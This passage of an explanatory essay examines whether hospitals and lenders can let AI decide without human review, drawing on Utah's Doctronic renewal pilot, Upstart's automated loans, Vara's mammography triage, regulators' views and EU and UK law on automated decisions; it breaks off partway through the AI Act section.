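# Whether healthcare and finance can remove human oversight from AI decisions

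## Kinds of human oversight and the decisions at issue

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its output and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, insurers and banks have long used software to advise their staff. Some of that software can now carry out a decision before any employee has looked at the case, for example by sending a renewed prescription to a pharmacy or money to a borrower. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns one or more people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a person with no means to change anything cannot do.

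Such a decision often involves both a provider, which builds or sells the AI system, and a deployer, the hospital, insurer or bank that uses it. The people who oversee the system can work for either, which makes some public figures on automation hard to interpret. Upstart, a US company whose lending software more than 100 banks and credit unions use, reports that over 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". That wording covers only Upstart's own staff, so employees of the bank or credit union may still review some of these loans.

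### Four forms of oversight

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital where AI looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The software marks suspicious regions and gives the probability of a bleed. If a radiologist must examine and approve each output before it takes effect, the hospital has *case-by-case review*, often called a "human in the loop". Under *live monitoring*, or a "human on the loop", outputs take effect without anyone's approval, but a person watches the system run and can stop or override it. Under *review on request*, a person re-examines a decision only after the patient or customer asks or complains. Under *system-level oversight*, people set limits for the system as a whole, test it, audit samples of its decisions and can withdraw it. In the hospital, the people who provide system-level oversight are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and safety officers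 who watch for drift, a change in the system's accuracy over time.

Some writers define these categories differently. *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), a law firm's analysis of the EU's AI Act, uses "human in command" for high-level control. In its example, software decides pay rises, and the overseer checks that the overall pattern respects some level of parity without reviewing any individual employee's rise. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone able to intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including people whom others would place "on" it.

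"Removing human oversight" can therefore mean a small change or a large one. A clinic that stops asking a doctor to sign each renewal has dropped case-by-case review, but it may still monitor the system, re-examine cases when patients complain and audit a sample every month. If it drops all four forms of oversight, nobody will answer complaints or notice if the system stops working properly.

Even then, people would still be involved indirectly. Crootof and colleagues point out that humans choose the training data, frame the question and act on the answer, and that where the "loop" ends depends partly on how it is described. Lifts no longer have operators, for example, but a passenger still calls the lift and picks the floor. But an engineer who chose the training data two years ago cannot catch an error in today's case. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, since a firm may be liable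 for a decision that none of its staff saw.

Human review can also be nominal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. This tendency to defer to machines is called automation bias. Pressure from management can have the same result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices. The EDPS says many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

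For this reason, a *fully automated decision* means one that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement in that case, even if a person is recorded as the decision-maker. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a similar test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but adds that the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

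### A repeat prescription

Prescription renewals often get little human attention already. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians who work through a queue of requests and approve them with limited review of recent tests or changes in health. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The agency supervises an AI renewal pilot and was answering its critics, and it concedes that precise national data on the depth of review are limited. Still, if the description is right, automation would sometimes replace a quick signature rather than a careful examination.

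The pilot concerns Doctronic, a company whose chatbot handles renewals. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It excludes new prescriptions and controlled substances. A request runs like this:

1. *Identity.* The patient opens an account and an outside company verifies who they are. A clerk could do this by comparing documents.
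2. *The label.* The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the account. A pharmacy technician could check the photograph, but under the agreement a failed match ends the request, and the patient gets an address for technical support.
3. *The dispensing record.* The system queries Surescripts, a US service that holds records of the prescriptions patients have filled. If a newer prescription shows a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
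4. *The clinical questions.* The chatbot goes through eight checks: the drug's name, dose and route; the condition it treats; whether it is working; side effects; interactions with other medicines; recent illness and laboratory tests; allergies; and current symptoms. The patient can ask for a doctor here, as at any other point.
5. *The decision.* The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It approves the renewal or, if the case is complex or raises a safety concern, passes it to a doctor. Case-by-case review belongs at this step, and for the first 250 patients a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
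6. *The pharmacy.* The renewal arrives with a notice that it came from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Drug Topics (2026) gives a reason to value this check: a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot cannot.
7. *Afterwards.* For the next 1,000 patients doctors review every decision retrospectively. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state can end the agreement at any time.

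Across the phases, doctors go from reviewing decisions before they take effect to reviewing them afterwards. Reviewing every case afterwards may catch the same errors, but by then the patient may have taken the tablets. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026.

Live monitoring is harder to find in this design. Doctronic promises real-time checks on every conversation, but software does much of the checking, including a second language model that grades the first. Under In Principle's analysis of the AI Act, machines may support a human overseer but not replace one. By that standard, the checks count as live monitoring only to the extent that a person follows them and can act.

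The quality of a review also depends on what information the reviewer has. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it does not reliably show kidney function, blood pressure trends or a recent diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention. A doctor at step 5 who has only that record and the chatbot's notes is missing the same information as the system. The pilot treats chronic disease, and the Utah office accepts that this gap matters most there, because the right dose depends on how the patient has changed over time.

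### A personal loan

Loan decisions vary more from lender to lender, but the basic steps are similar. An applicant fills in an online form with their income, debts and the sum they want. Software verifies their identity and income and obtains a credit report. A credit model then estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender's rules determine from that estimate whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. If the applicant accepts an offer, the lender pays out the loan. An older ICO guide, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, uses an online decision to award a loan as a standard example of a decision without human involvement.

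A person could be involved at most of these points. An employee can examine payslips that the software fails to verify. An underwriter, the specialist who judges credit risk, can read the file before the lender commits to the loan. A refused applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. People can also oversee the system as a whole. Managers choose the cut-off below which the lender refuses, and analysts test whether the model's predictions come true. US bank examiners assess this work under their own framework. The provider and deployer can divide these tasks. According to the rating agency KBRA, Upstart's lending partners use its application process, credit model and verification but make loans under their own underwriting standards. The bank can thus control the rules without seeing individual files.

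PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports that 91% of Upstart's loans were fully automated in the third quarter of 2025. That figure doesn't cover applicants who didn't get a loan. A refusal is an *adverse decision*, one that goes against the person concerned, and the case for human review is different for such decisions. A lender loses money on bad approvals, so it has a strong reason to look for them. When it refuses someone by mistake, it loses some interest, and the rejected applicant may be the only one who ever suspects an error.

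### Four ways the law can bear on automation

The bluntest approach is to forbid automation. Crootof and colleagues cite Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits "solely automated" decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions. The AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, requiring two people to verify a result, such as a face match from a camera, before anyone acts on it. *In Principle* finds no other explicit requirement for case-by-case review in the Act. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

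Law can also reserve an act to licensed people, as rules on who may prescribe drugs do. Legislators wrote many of these rules long before software could prescribe, but Crootof and colleagues observe that, under them, a system that recommends a drug needs a human to prescribe it. To allow Doctronic's pilot, Utah had to use a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited arrangement in which the state waives rules so that a company can test a product under conditions.

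A third approach lets the automated decision stand but gives the affected person a right to human review. The UK moved toward this approach on 5 February 2026, when new provisions replaced its version of Article 22 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, including health data. Offering this right costs a firm far less than reviewing every decision, but it helps only people who know the decision was automated and who object.

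Finally, the law can let a firm automate as it likes but make it liable for compensation if its system wrongfully harms someone. That liability can still influence a firm's decisions about human review. Crootof and colleagues warn that companies may put a person into the process to absorb the blame, giving the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver moments before a crash. A doctor with a few seconds per case could be in much the same position.

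These approaches can apply to the same decision. Utah's agreement suspends licensing rules for the renewal service and requires Doctronic to offer a doctor to any patient who asks. It also preserves every legal remedy an injured patient would otherwise have.

### Why firms want to remove review, and where it matters most

The most obvious motive for removing human review is the volume of decisions. Healthesystems' *Utah Will Allow AI Prescription Renewal for Chronic Conditions* (2026) relays a state announcement that renewals account for 80% of medication activity. Each renewal takes some of a clinician's time, and all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. In lending, an employee may take as long to review a small loan as a large one, so review uses up a larger share of the return on small loans.

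Delay harms patients too. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the Utah office expects an automated renewal to take minutes. The office also cites an estimate that links some 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost, side effects and forgetfulness. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, and nobody yet knows how many.

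The value of human review depends on the time available and the consequences of a wrong decision. A bank that screens card payments for fraud has seconds at most, so a person cannot approve each one. A loan application can usually wait a day. For a suspected brain haemorrhage, waiting for a second opinion may do more harm than the error it would catch. Some mistakes are easy to undo. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription renewal until the patient collects it, and a lender can reverse a refusal, though perhaps not before the applicant has lost the car or flat the loan was for.

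Severity can differ even within one service. In May 2026 the Utah office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list of about 190 medicines that Doctronic may renew. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and sending the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. It proposed no such conditions for the allergy tablets on the same list.

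## Three positions on removing human review

People who argue about automating decisions in hospitals and banks usually take one of three positions. Some hold that a person must decide every consequential case. Others would let AI decide alone on a narrow task once evidence shows that it is safe. A third group doubts that reviewing each case achieves much and would rather hold firms responsible for the system as a whole. Almost everyone qualifies their position in important ways.

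### A person must decide every consequential case

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of Doctronic's pilot only after patients could use it. In April its eleven members, all doctors or physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued mainly that each refill calls for a fresh assessment, in which the prescriber may have to adjust the dose, look for side effects, check for new interactions and confirm that the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

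On this account, the signature is just the visible last step of a small medical examination. Doctors also let prescriptions expire partly to bring patients in and check on their other health problems, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Even a system that renewed every prescription correctly would remove that visit.

Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the US consumer group Public Citizen, argues instead from AI's legal status. AI is software and not a licensed professional, so in Steinbrook's view it should neither refill prescriptions autonomously nor call itself an "AI doctor". The column does not explain why a licence matters, but there are at least two plausible reasons. A licence shows that its holder has met a standard of competence, though software can also pass an examination. The state can also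 revoke a licence if the holder fails a patient, which threatens a professional's career in a way that has no parallel for software.

In 2020, the heads of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America made a more technical version of the case in a letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, about software that would clear normal scans by itself. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that scanners and imaging methods vary too much between hospitals, that algorithms often did badly on varied groups of patients, and that nobody had a way to ensure that performance would last. They added that radiologists use context and notice unexpected findings, such as emphysema on a scan taken after an accident. The letter is six years old, a long time in this field, so it is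 better evidence of how radiologists have reasoned than of what the two societies think in 2026.

Lending usually has no licensed professional to defend, so the argument rests more on what a decision-maker owes the person affected. Crootof and colleagues set out this reasoning without endorsing it. A person can give reasons for a refusal and listen to an objection, while a complex model's decision may have no explanation that anyone can follow. Some Europeans go further and regard a human decision-maker as a fundamental right because, in their view, a purely automated decision treats the applicant as a bundle of data. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this view, on which the mere presence of a human shows respect, from a weaker one, on which the human matters because they can hear the applicant's side. A bank could satisfy the weaker form by offering review on request. Only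 the strong form requires a person in every case, but an employee who spends four seconds on a file seems to show the applicant little respect.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A consequential decision depends on facts about the individual that the record may lack, or that may have changed since someone last updated it.
2. Society entrusts such decisions to people who have shown that they are competent and who owe duties to the patient or customer. Software cannot owe a duty.
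3. When a decision harms someone, a particular person must be able to answer for it.
4. Some errors are rare but grave, so a low average error rate is not enough.
5. A qualified person who examines a case before the decision takes effect will catch many of these errors.
6. Therefore a qualified person should decide every consequential case.

The Board's argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, but the Board offers no evidence for it. Its letter describes what a careful prescriber should do at each renewal. The Utah office that runs the pilot replies that many clinicians approve renewals with little review. If that is right, the Board's argument counts against current practice nearly as much as against the chatbot. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because a medical director could answer personally for every renewal a system issues without having seen any of them, much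 as the head of a laboratory answers for tests that machines run overnight.

None of these groups asks for a permanent ban. The Board wrote that it wants to help find safe ways to bring AI into medicine. The radiologists opposed autonomous software "at this time" but welcomed it for one use, searching scans for signs of undiagnosed chronic disease. Steinbrook's column ends with a demand that state medical boards, not commerce departments, decide when and how AI enters patient care. At least part of the disagreement is therefore about who should judge the evidence, and whether they should do so before or after launch.

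### AI may decide alone in bounded tasks

Supporters of automation reply that withholding a decision can hurt people too. If a patient runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment, no reviewer has made a mistake and no error log records the harm. The Utah office and Doctronic base their case on this harm, citing the shortage of doctors and the patients who stop taking their medicine. Stanford Law School has doubts about much of the pilot but accepts that it addresses real problems of access and cost.

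Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast cancer screening, applies the same reasoning to radiology. Screening programmes have each mammogram read twice, and Vara says about 97% are normal. It reports more than 250,000 screenings a month on its platform. At two readings each, that would be about half a million readings, roughly 485,000 of them of normal images. Radiologists are scarce, and most of this work is confirming that nothing is wrong.

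Early mammography software marked regions of an image for the radiologist to look at. Later products also rated how suspicious each region was, but a radiologist still read every exam. Vara's new product, Autonomous Triage, reports an exam as normal without a radiologist reading it, but only if the software classes the exam as clearly normal. It has a CE certificate, which a company needs to sell a medical device in the EU. Vara says it is the first product of its kind to get one for mammograms, although software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor came years earlier.

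Vara also has a monitoring system, called ATMON, to address the radiologists' worry about performance over time. It tracks changes in each screening site's X-ray equipment, the rate at which the site finds cancers and the rate at which it calls women back for further tests. If any of these signals goes outside its set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. The radiologists complained in 2020 that this kind of mechanism was missing. However, this description comes from the company that sells the system, so it is uncertain how well the system works.

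ATMON is also limited because it monitors rates at a site, which can reveal a problem across hundreds of exams but not that the software misread one woman's mammogram. Vara compares its product to an autopilot that hands back control in critical situations. The comparison is slightly generous, because a pilot stays in the cockpit for the whole flight, while nobody looks at the mammograms the software handles alone. To its credit, Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt Autonomous Triage straight away. It says the certificate establishes a framework for deploying such software safely, and it expects broader research in real screening programmes to follow.

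Libertarians also argue that patients should be free to use a cheap service if they want to, and that competition will sort good tools from bad ones. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomes Doctronic's price of $4 a refill and the FDA's decision not to intervene. It cites an estimate that widespread use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US healthcare spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. That estimate covers AI of every kind, most of which needs no change to human review.

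Vara accepts that someone should test the product before it acts alone, but the appeal to competition drops this condition. Patients can easily compare prices and waiting times, but they are badly placed to notice that a chatbot overlooked a drug interaction. By the time they do notice, it is too late for competition to help them. Even Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner whom Reason quotes, spoke of letting *doctors* choose from a competitive market, which is different from letting patients do without a doctor.

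Leaving aside the purely libertarian version, the argument is as follows:

1. Delay, cost and staff shortages harm people, and this harm counts for as much as harm from wrong decisions.
2. In a task with clear limits, testers can measure how often a system errs and how badly, and compare it with the people who do the work now.
3. If the system does at least as well as they do, a human check on every case costs time and money and adds little safety.
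4. The system can pass difficult cases to a person, and people can restrict or stop it if its performance falls.
5. Therefore, within those limits and once the evidence is in, AI may decide alone.

The difficulty is deciding how much evidence is enough, especially for the rare and grave errors that worry the Board. Suppose doctors find no serious error among the first 250 patients in Utah's pilot, whose renewals they check in advance. If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a clean result could not rule out a rate that high. After another 1,000 patients without a serious error, they still could not rule out a rate of about 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 patients. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error.

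However, clinicians also make mistakes on renewals, and without their error rate, nobody can say whether 0.24% would be better or worse. A state would have to measure both to settle the question. Stanford Law School notes that there is little evidence from before the launch, and that Utah has planned neither an independent evaluation nor publication of Doctronic's own findings. Even if the argument's premises are sound, a particular pilot may not meet them.

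### Hold firms responsible for the whole system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes from research on human behaviour that people cannot reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions. Both arguments so far assume that human review works, and differ over whether it is worthwhile. Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including 23 laws and bills, and found that lawmakers mostly made the same assumption.

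Green's second point is that a useless reviewer does harm as well as wasting money. Many of these policies let an agency use an algorithm only if a human makes the final decision. An official who doubts the algorithm's accuracy can cite the human reviewer and go ahead anyway. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame a junior employee. The staff who validated Australia's Robodebt notices under volume targets were in roughly this position.

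Banks and clinics differ in several ways from the courts, police and welfare offices that Green wrote about. A bank, for instance, loses money on bad loans, so it has some reason of its own to want an accurate model. But several of the 41 documents also cover private organisations, and Green says much of the analysis applies to them too.

Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Sensible people make it because they expect a fast, consistent machine and a person who is good at context to combine their strengths. But the combination also creates errors that neither would make alone. The person can defer to the machine, lose skills they no longer practise, or take over at the worst moment with incomplete information.

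They illustrate this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core because their instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Having operators in the loop with full authority to act made the accident worse. A doctor who approves renewals from a chatbot's notes could make a similar mistake if the notes leave out an important symptom.

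Crootof and colleagues then list nine possible roles for the human, and correcting errors is only one of them. A person might also be there to explain decisions, to slow the system down, to absorb blame as a "liability sponge", to show that somebody has done something about the risk, or to keep a job as a "warm body". They cite the American Medical Association's preference for the term "augmented intelligence", which guarantees the doctor a place, as an example of the last. It is fair to suspect self-interest here, but that doesn't refute the Utah Board's medical argument, and Doctronic and Vara could be suspected of it too.

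The roles can conflict. Correcting errors takes time, information and the power to overrule the AI, none of which a reviewer needs to sign off and serve as a liability sponge. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which role they intend and to regulate the human and the machine as one system, as they say regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no side on whether AI should make a given decision, and say they disagree about it among themselves. Price expects medical AI to do a great deal of good, while Crootof and Kaminski are more sceptical.

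In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the phrase "human in the loop" itself. "Loop" made sense for remotely controlled robots, which sent sensor data to an operator and received instructions back. A system that scores loan applications has no such loop. It takes in data from many places and produces a decision, and the phrase doesn't specify what the employee nearby sees or can change. Companies can use the phrase misleadingly, as some use "green" on packaging, hence the paper's title. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. They add that the label can leave people with less protection, because some European data rights apply only to decisions made "solely" by machine.

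### What the financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have also come to doubt case-by-case review, largely because of the speed and volume at which AI agents can act. These systems carry out a series of actions, such as purchases or trades, by themselves. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' conference in June 2026 that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop for everything agents do (Seers, 2026). In the speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task AI can complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and perhaps faster since. She has in mind controls that work on whole markets, such as a kill switch that halts trading if faulty models set off a crash.

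Banks and insurers had told the Bank of England much the same thing at three meetings in late 2025. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records their view that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several firms wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also had a financial interest, since they would pay for the reviewers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, which advises the Bank on AI, also expected human review to come under growing strain.

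In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported an even blunter message from two officials, who said that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They said a financial firm should assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as it would have done before the technology arrived. One official was from the Bank of England. The article's summary places the other at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, but another version names Iosco, which does the same for securities regulators.

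Despite these remarks, regulators still see a place for human review. In a consultation report of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. It suggests that a firm's board might forbid fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business, and that agents might need human approval for payments above a certain value. It also proposes that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything, which is an easy and sensible test for rubber-stamping. The FSB holds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

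The UK's Financial Conduct Authority takes a similar position. Berchem, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, quotes the regulator's chief executive as saying that accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear" and that boards must understand the risks. Neither demand requires anyone to approve individual decisions.

The reasoning that these critics and regulators share, more or less, is this:

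1. A duty to review each case protects people only if reviewers can and do catch errors.
2. They often cannot, because they defer to the machine or lack the time, the information or the authority to disagree.
3. A reviewer who catches little still does harm, by making a bad system look safe and by drawing blame away from those who chose it.
4. The people who design, buy and configure a system have far more control over its errors than someone who sees one output at a time.
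5. Therefore the law should hold the organisation responsible for the whole system, and require review of each case only where the reviewer has a defined job and evidence shows that they can do it.

Green explicitly rejects reading this as support for removing reviewers, though some firms will read it that way. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. The agency could not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with a human in charge. In this respect, the proposal is stricter than the Utah Board's position, since the Board would presumably let a doctor consult Doctronic's software and then sign. Private firms have no obvious equivalent of public approval. A regulator's approval might serve, though the regulator would need staff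 who could judge the evidence.

The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Breeden was talking about payments and trades that an agent may make by the thousand. Speed is a much weaker reason to skip the review of a refused mortgage or a denied operation. Responsibility for the whole system also does little to help an applicant who was wrongly refused. An audit can show that a bank's model rejects too many self-employed people without identifying which of them deserved a loan. Unless applicants can ask for a review, or the bank reopens old files after the audit, the bank may be accountable for the system and still never correct the wrongful refusals.

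### Licensing the software

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, suggests that if licences are what make medical decisions safe, perhaps the AI should have to earn one. This proposal doesn't fit neatly into any of the three positions. Bressman observes that the FDA's rules for medical software suit a tool that has one narrow use, such as reading CT scans, and can be tested for accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. A generative model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation, which in Bressman's view makes it more like a practitioner than a device. By April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative models.

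A licence would work much as it does for doctors. A model would have to demonstrate set competencies before it could practise, with or without supervision, and would then need continued monitoring and the equivalent of further education. Bressman does not think an ordinary medical exam would be enough, because models can excel at exam questions and still invent facts, flatter the patient or give different answers to the same problem. The tests would have to check for those failings before a model was used with patients.

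Bressman also wants a central authority to set the standard, citing the history of medical licensing. In the nineteenth century, American patients faced a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners. After the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed how much medical schools varied, reforms set common national requirements. States still issue licences, but they rely on national bodies for the standards. Bressman sees Utah's approach as a return to the earlier period, because a company chooses its own benchmarks, persuades a state that they are adequate, launches, and promises to study the results later.

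The proposal takes the Utah Board's concern for proven competence seriously but drops the idea that only a human can have it. It leaves open how to replace the other function of a licence, which is to make doctors careful because they fear losing it. A model has no such fear, so the pressure would have to fall on the company behind it. Suspending a model would also affect far more patients than suspending one doctor, because it stops every copy at once. That is good if the model is dangerous, but thousands of people might find themselves without a prescriber on the same morning. Regulators would also have to decide how large an update can be before the model must qualify again. These problems don't rule out the proposal, but the analogy with doctors is little help in solving them.

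### Four questions on which they part

Steinbrook and the Board rely on the licensing rules that Utah waived for its pilot. Where such a rule is in force, evidence of safety can support changing the law, but a firm must still follow it. What the law forbids varies by country and sector, and lending laws contain few rules of this kind.

The positions differ on who is responsible when no person has reviewed an AI decision. The Utah Board holds that a licensed person is responsible for each decision, while Green and the financial regulators would hold the organisation responsible. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School, and Breeden lists liability for agents' mistaken transactions among the issues regulators have yet to settle. If courts let each party shift the blame to another, holding firms responsible for the whole system will have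 very little effect in practice.

Whether reviewers catch errors is the most important of the four questions, and the one experiments can best address. If reviewers with enough time and information catch many serious errors, then Green has found a fault in how organisations set up review, and they could fix it. If even good reviewers catch few, the Board loses its safety argument and has to rely on duty and dignity alone. The answer could easily differ between reviewing mammograms and reviewing loan files.

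*What can replace human reviewers?* Vara relies on monitoring at each site, the financial regulators rely on limits and kill switches, and data protection law provides a right to a review. These controls differ in when they act and in whether they can find a single wrong decision or only a pattern. A control that detects a fault after five hundred cases may be adequate for small loans, which a lender can correct, but it would be too late for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

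## European and British law on fully automated decisions

Whether a bank or hospital may leave a decision to software depends mainly on two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decision, so a firm needs a legal reason to make it without a person. The AI Act regulates the system that makes the decision, though its main requirements do not apply until late 2027. A firm must comply with both. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions.

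### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about someone rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article also covers automatic approvals, since a loan agreement has legal effects.

The article gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which lawyers could read as either a ban or a right to object. The Court of Justice of the EU read it as a ban in 2023, so a firm that makes these decisions without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects.

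Adding an employee to the process does not necessarily avoid the ban. Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a person's involvement counts only if they consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS goes further, advising deployers to presume that a decision is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to supervise the system accordingly. This advice concerns good practice, and the EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law.

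The ban has three exceptions:

- *Contract.* A firm may automate a decision if that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Lenders would most like to use this exception, but they made loans for centuries without software, so it is hard to call automation strictly necessary. The 2018 guidelines rule it out if the firm has an effective alternative that intrudes less on privacy. They do accept that sheer volume can make human involvement impractical, which helps a national online lender more than a small credit union.
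- *Legislation.* EU or national law may authorise the decision if it also protects the person. Germany's data protection act, for instance, lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant what the customer asked for, or when they apply binding fee scales for medical treatment. If a fee scale leads the insurer to pay less than the customer claimed, the customer can ask for a person to intervene.
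- *Explicit consent.* The person may agree to an automated decision. Consent has to be free, so a bank that offers no other route to a loan will struggle to rely on it.

A firm that uses the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision, which in effect provides human review on request. The firm normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex. The reviewer may still reach the same decision as the software.

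Even under one of the three exceptions, an automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals do not usually need a patient's consent under the GDPR to process a scan, because the regulation has a separate ground for diagnosis and treatment. But Article 22 does not include that ground for automated decisions. A hospital that lawfully runs scans through software for a radiologist to check may therefore need a new legal basis if the radiologist stops checking.

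Lenders can fall under the same rule without intending to. In 2024 the EU Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even where the customer needed no prescription. A credit model that learns from payments to clinics in applicants' bank statements could also be using health data.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

In lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another acts on it, and for years it was unclear which of them Article 22 covered. The EU Court answered this in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that it only informed banks, which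 made the decisions themselves.

The Court disagreed in December 2023, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The bank would have to explain a score that it did not calculate and might not understand, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to. Treating the score itself as a decision gives SCHUFA that duty.

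The ruling also means that a credit agency needs its own Article 22 exception, which is awkward for a company that may never have dealt with the applicant. A German statute on credit scoring might have supplied one, but the Court seriously doubted that it complied with EU law and left the question to the German court. The Court also did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that combines the score with income and account history in its own model might fall outside the ruling, but that model's output could then be the automated decision. In principle, the reasoning extends to medicine, where a company might sell a risk score that a hospital follows almost every time.

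The ruling in C-203/22, about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerns what people can find out about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what that phrase meant.

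In February 2025 the EU Court held that a firm making an automated decision must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but the firm may be able to comply by showing how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with €200 less in monthly debt repayments. A firm that considers some of this information a trade secret must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

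The Court requires an explanation for automated refusals but does not require a person to write it. This partly answers the objection that such refusals come without reasons. A lender may be unable to comply if its model is so complex that nobody can say what would have changed the outcome.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, those whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 is mainly about how the provider designs the system. The people who oversee it must be able to:

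- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it runs;
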